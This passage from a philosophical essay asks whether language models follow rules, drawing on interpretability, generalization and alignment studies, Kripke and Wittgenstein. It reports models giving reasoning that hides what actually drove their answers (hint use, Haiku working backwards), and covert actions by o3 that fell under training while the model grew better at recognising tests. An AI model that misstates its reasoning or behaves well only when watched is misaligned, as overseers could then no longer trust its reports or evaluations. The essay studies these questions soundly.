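A model's answer sometimes depends on something its stated reasoning leaves out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the first option was correct in every example question. Models followed the pattern and chose the first option, but generally gave other reasons. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When the hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them in about 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in about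 39 per cent.

In Anthropic's study of Haiku, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, although it can't calculate that cosine directly. The prompt said that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, and the researchers' analysis suggests that it got this by dividing 4 by 5. When they changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to fit it. When the problem instead needed the square root of 0.64, Haiku worked out the root correctly whatever the user suggested. Its reasoning could therefore guide its answer in the square root problem, but in the cosine problem Haiku worked backwards from the answer it had been given.

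Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, examined how much a model relies on the carries it writes down. He compared three successive versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on sums of up to six digits. The first had learned from example answers, the second also from comparisons between better and worse responses, and the third also from rewards for answers that a computer could check. In the two versions he tested for this, the first and third, Dalton could tell from the internal activity whether a column had a carry. But altering this activity rarely made the model continue as if the carry had changed. One method produced the predicted answer in 12.5 per cent of 64 cases for the third version, and another never did.

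The written carries had clearer effects. Dalton blocked the model from using a chosen line of its reasoning and measured how much its predictions for later steps and for the answer changed. Blocking a line that applied a carry changed the predictions of the second and third versions more than those of the first. All three versions also got more sums right when he gave them reasoning written by the third.

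So when the third version writes that it carries 1, the written carry can partly explain the next digit, much as a small 1 above a column does for someone adding on paper. This supports the guidance premise for some written steps. It doesn't show that the model takes the carry to *support* the next digit, and Reiland raised this objection to Miller's account of inference. The second version was about as sensitive to written carries as the third but had no comparable gain in accuracy, so a model can depend on a step without using it correctly.

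### Testing for plus and quus

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's puzzle about plus and quus to language models. A model is trained on only finitely many sums, so getting further sums right does not establish which rule it has learned. They tested whether ten models, including versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, could apply a stated rule as the cases became harder.

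One prompt gave the model two numbers and a procedure for adding them. The model had to add the last digits and any carry, write the resulting digit in front of those it already had, drop the last digit of each number, and repeat until nothing was left, writing down every intermediate state. The researchers tested 100 pairs of numbers at each length. Qwen3-32B gave the right sum for 90 per cent of five-digit pairs and 39 per cent of 35-digit pairs, while Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82 per cent to 0.

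People make mistakes in long sums too, and a few slips don't show that someone is following a different rule. If Qwen3-32B were equally likely to slip at every step, its score on five-digit numbers would predict about 48 per cent on 35-digit numbers, not far above what it achieved. The same calculation predicts about 25 per cent for the Llama model, so slips at a constant rate don't explain why it got none right.

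Qwen3-32B did worse on the intermediate states. Of its 90 correct five-digit sums, only 24 came with a correct record of the procedure. In the other 66 cases, it conformed to the rule for addition but did not carry out the instruction as written. Perhaps it found these sums in some other way, as Haiku does, and filled in the states incorrectly.

The researchers also tested whether models could apply a rule they had found themselves. For example, a model had to write a general formula for a problem about selling eggs, such as (a − b − c) × d, and then use it on a problem about ceramic blanks with the same structure. Qwen3-32B wrote the right formula for 191 of 214 problems. It then solved 181 of the corresponding new problems, but only 90 when the researchers made the largest change to the range of the numbers, so it often failed to apply a rule it had stated correctly.

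These models date from 2024 and 2025 and were well behind the leading systems by October 2026, so their scores do not show what language models in general can do. Even a perfect score would not answer Kripke's sceptic, as Barman and colleagues acknowledge, because it would only add cases to a finite record. But their test can show that a model reached a right answer without using the procedure in the prompt, which can't be seen from the answer alone.

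### Training on written rules

Developers have also tried training models to use written rules. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024), researchers put the rules for addition in the input of Llama-2-7B and trained it to quote the relevant part at each step. It got 91.1 per cent of nine-digit sums right, and this training worked much better than training on answers alone or on worked steps without the rules. The model needed 150,000 examples, whereas the more capable GPT-3.5 needed only 100 to learn to add numbers of up to 12 digits.

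OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", which Melody Guan and colleagues described in 2024, applies a similar idea to safety rules. Earlier models had to infer the rules from many labelled examples, much like Wittgenstein's pupil. In the new method, a model first receives the relevant rules with each request and writes an answer with reasoning that refers to them. The developers keep the good responses, remove the rules from the requests, and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without them. They then train it further with rewards from a second model, which is given the rules and judges its answers.

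In 2025 OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research used a version of this method to teach models not to deceive or secretly work against their users and developers. In their tests, the rate of such covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The researchers cautioned that the models had also become more likely to recognise that they were being tested, which could account for some of the improvement. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test resembles the clerk who gets his bills right because the manager checks the till. He may still be following the rules of arithmetic, but the manager can learn little from his good record about what he does when nobody checks.

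In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, and tries to give reasons for the rules it includes. It worries that training on a narrow rule may teach a model the wrong lesson. A model trained always to recommend professional help when people discuss their emotions, even when this doesn't help them, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. The constitution also has a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude is supposed to keep to these even when it can't immediately answer an argument for breaking them.

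Having a reason *for* a rule is different from having the rule *as* one's reason, so a model trained this way does not satisfy the reason premise just because it has received reasons. Harriet Smith can follow Emma's rule about letters without knowing why Emma thinks it wise. Joseph Raz argued in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) that a rule often works by excluding some of the considerations one would otherwise weigh. The absolute prohibitions are meant to work this way, since Claude should not reconsider them whenever somebody offers a clever argument.

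An experiment could compare teaching a model a rule alone with teaching it the rule and the reason for it. Suppose developers teach two copies of a model never to quote prices by phone, and tell only the second that this is because prices change overnight. A customer then phones about an item whose price is fixed by law. If the second copy quotes the price, it has probably learned the rule's purpose. But a first copy that refuses may be following the rule just as well, or better. A better test of whether either copy follows the rule would be whether, after quoting a price by mistake, it takes the price back because it should not have quoted it.

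### The laws of war

Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, uses Boghossian's account of rule-following to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had argued that such weapons might obey the laws of war more reliably than soldiers, because soldiers get angry and frightened. Schieman replies that these laws are much harder to follow than they look. They range from specific commands to abstract principles, and they contain words such as "reasonable", whose meaning depends on how a community uses them. A soldier also has to interpret each law in light of others, as with a 1907 ban on killing enemies "treacherously", which lawyers generally take to forbid assassination.

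Schieman calls whether machines could do this an empirical question and says that the difficulties may not be insurmountable. His main concern is with machines that learn from examples of lawful conduct without representing the laws themselves. Kripke's puzzle applies to such a machine. It might learn something very close to the rule that it must never intentionally target civilians, but not that exact rule, and nobody could find the difference by inspecting the network. Schieman adds that networks do well on cases similar to their training data but struggle with new ones.

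With language models, engineers no longer have to translate "reasonable" into a formal definition before a machine can use the word. They can give a model the treaties, military manuals and rules of engagement as text. The model can therefore represent the laws explicitly, which Schieman thought necessary for extending them to new cases. But the models that Barman and colleagues tested were given an explicit rule and often did not carry it out. A system's written justification for an attack might also be no more accurate than Haiku's account of carrying.

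Schieman has some sympathy with the reply that a weapon only needs to comply with the law, whatever its reasons. Reliable compliance clearly matters most for protecting civilians. But nobody can test every situation in a war. If a system attacks only lawful targets *because* the law forbids attacking others, there is some reason to expect it to do the same in a situation that the testers never imagined.

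### Standing in a practice

Some philosophers and researchers think that better performance could never be enough for rule-following. *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (Schlangen, 2022) distinguishes norm conformance, which developers train models for, from norm participation. A program that writes captions may reliably produce "There is a tiger" for pictures of tigers. A speaker who says this also takes it to be what one *ought* to say. If the animal has spots, a friend can tell her that tigers have stripes, and she can accept the correction, defend herself or ask who made the rule. Schlangen thinks that higher accuracy would not turn conformance into participation, because people also dispute what the right standard is. In 1893, for example, the United States Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes counted as vegetables for tax purposes.

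When Schlangen wrote, GPT-3 could not see an object that someone held up to the screen, and he admitted that testing it this way was unfair. Later assistants can examine a photograph, give a reason for calling the animal a leopard and withdraw the claim when someone points out the stripes, so they participate at least outwardly. But Schlangen also holds that a system cannot take on commitments, because it cannot suffer the consequences if its claims are unwarranted, so the organisation that deploys it must answer for them.

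Fenoglio's central argument in *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) is that when a person and a language model exchange messages, only people enforce standards of correctness, only people are accountable, and the model's words count for something only if people take them up. He thinks more capable models would not change this. In his view, having a commitment means occupying a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and no behavioural test can show that a system occupies such a position. He leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems one.

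This is plausible for signing contracts and giving testimony, which depend on other people's recognition, but much less so for addition. The captured bookkeeper was following the rules of arithmetic when he corrected a total, whether or not the soldiers gave him any standing. Fenoglio relies on the claim that no fact about an isolated system determines its normative status, which Baker and Hacker would reject for solitary rule-followers. If people confer standing, a model's lack of it may be due more to our institutions than to the model.

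Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the opposite view in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), arguing that systems like ChatGPT have beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions, rather than from the details of its program. They reason that if it answers a question, it normally knows something, and if it knows something, it believes it. Similarly, they argue that actions imply intentions. They reject the objection that a model is "just" a device for multiplying matrices or predicting words, and they argue that many things models are said to lack, such as a body, are not necessary for thought. They also point out that people make mistakes and invent explanations but are still thinkers.

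They are right that the program does not settle the matter, but their argument depends on taking the first observations literally, which their opponents dispute. Fenoglio could say that ChatGPT's words become an answer only when someone treats them as one. Even if ChatGPT does answer questions, we have to be careful about what we infer from that, since Haiku appeared to be recalling how it had added 36 and 59 when it was not.

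If Cappelen and Dever are right about desires, the machine premise may also be false. In *Machines of Meaning*, Nunes and Antunes (2024) connect language with goals more cautiously. They hold that an agent connects symbols to the world by experiencing the situations in which using them is relevant, and that the agent's goals determine what is relevant. They allow that somebody may have designed these goals. A defender of the interest premise could accept most of this and still ask whether a designed goal is the machine's own.
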